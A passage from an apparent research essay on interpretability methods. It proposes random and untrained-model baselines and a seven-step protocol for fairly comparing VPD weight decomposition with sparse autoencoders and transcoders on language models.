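An equivalent test for VPD is simple to build. For a $768\times768$ matrix $W$, one can choose 1,024 random read vectors as the columns of $V$ and solve $UV^\top=W$ for the write vectors in $U$. The parts then sum exactly to the weights but have no connection with the network's mechanisms. Training only the importance network on them would show how much of VPD's accuracy comes from that network, which is very large. Any sparsity the random parts achieved would be a minimum that VPD should exceed.

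Researchers should also run VPD and transcoders on an untrained copy of the target model. An untrained transformer has learned nothing, so if its decomposition gets a high interpretability score, the score may reflect patterns in the text more than the model's computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers.

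### A protocol

The following protocol combines these lessons. Each step addresses a dispute that the existing experiments leave open.

1. Apply VPD, SAEs, transcoders and all the simple baselines to the same networks. These should include the 67-million-parameter model, a larger language model, and small networks with known mechanisms, especially the one trained with the fourth power of the error, whose neurons each serve several features. The known networks would show whether VPD finds the right parts when mechanisms share weights. A further useful test bed is a transformer with bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input instead of applying a nonlinearity to one. The effect of one subcomponent on another is then a product that researchers can calculate exactly, which would show how much of the computation a list of active subcomponents leaves out.

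2. Check the scores before comparing the methods. On each network with known mechanisms, score the true parts and a random set. A measure that fails to put the true parts near the top has no place in the main comparison. This would settle whether a low score reflects a bad decomposition or a bad test.

3. Give every method the same training text and the same total computation, including the selecting network and the search for good settings. Include transcoders trained on a random mixture of replacement modes. This would show whether VPD's lead over locally trained transcoders, and its stability, come from decomposing weights or from more data and more varied training.

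4. Fix the counting rules before anyone sees the results. For example, the plan could specify three levels of KL divergence and compare description lengths at each, with the dictionary spread over a million and then a billion tokens. It should list totals with and without the selecting network, and include a version of VPD whose importance network reads only local activations. If the ranking changes with the rule, the dispute about which method is sparser is really about what to count, and the table of results would show where the change occurs.

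5. Train each method with at least five seeds. Chanin calculates that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations of the noise to count as reliably different, when five runs provide the estimate of that noise. If both methods have five runs and similar variation, a standard test lowers the threshold for their averages to about 1.5 standard deviations. Comparing the total weights in use on each input, as well as the separate parts, would also show whether the runs agree on the computation.

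6. Test interventions that no method trained on. VPD trains on masked weights and transcoders on reconstructed activations, so swapping in responses from altered inputs is more neutral ground. Researchers should write down what each explanation predicts before they run the intervention, and should choose test cases, such as emoticons, without using any of the decompositions. This is the most direct way to find out whether the parts describe the model's mechanisms or only satisfy their own training losses.

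7. Have a team that developed none of the methods run the final evaluation on private data. The developers could tune their own methods within the agreed budget and submit them, which would answer the objection that the VPD team put more effort into VPD than into the transcoders. Mueller and colleagues already keep a private test set with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. Their benchmark was the basis of a 2025 competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from methods that used nonlinear functions to find features. Outside entrants can therefore improve on the baselines that a benchmark's own designers supply, and a transcoder specialist might do the same for the transcoders in the VPD study.
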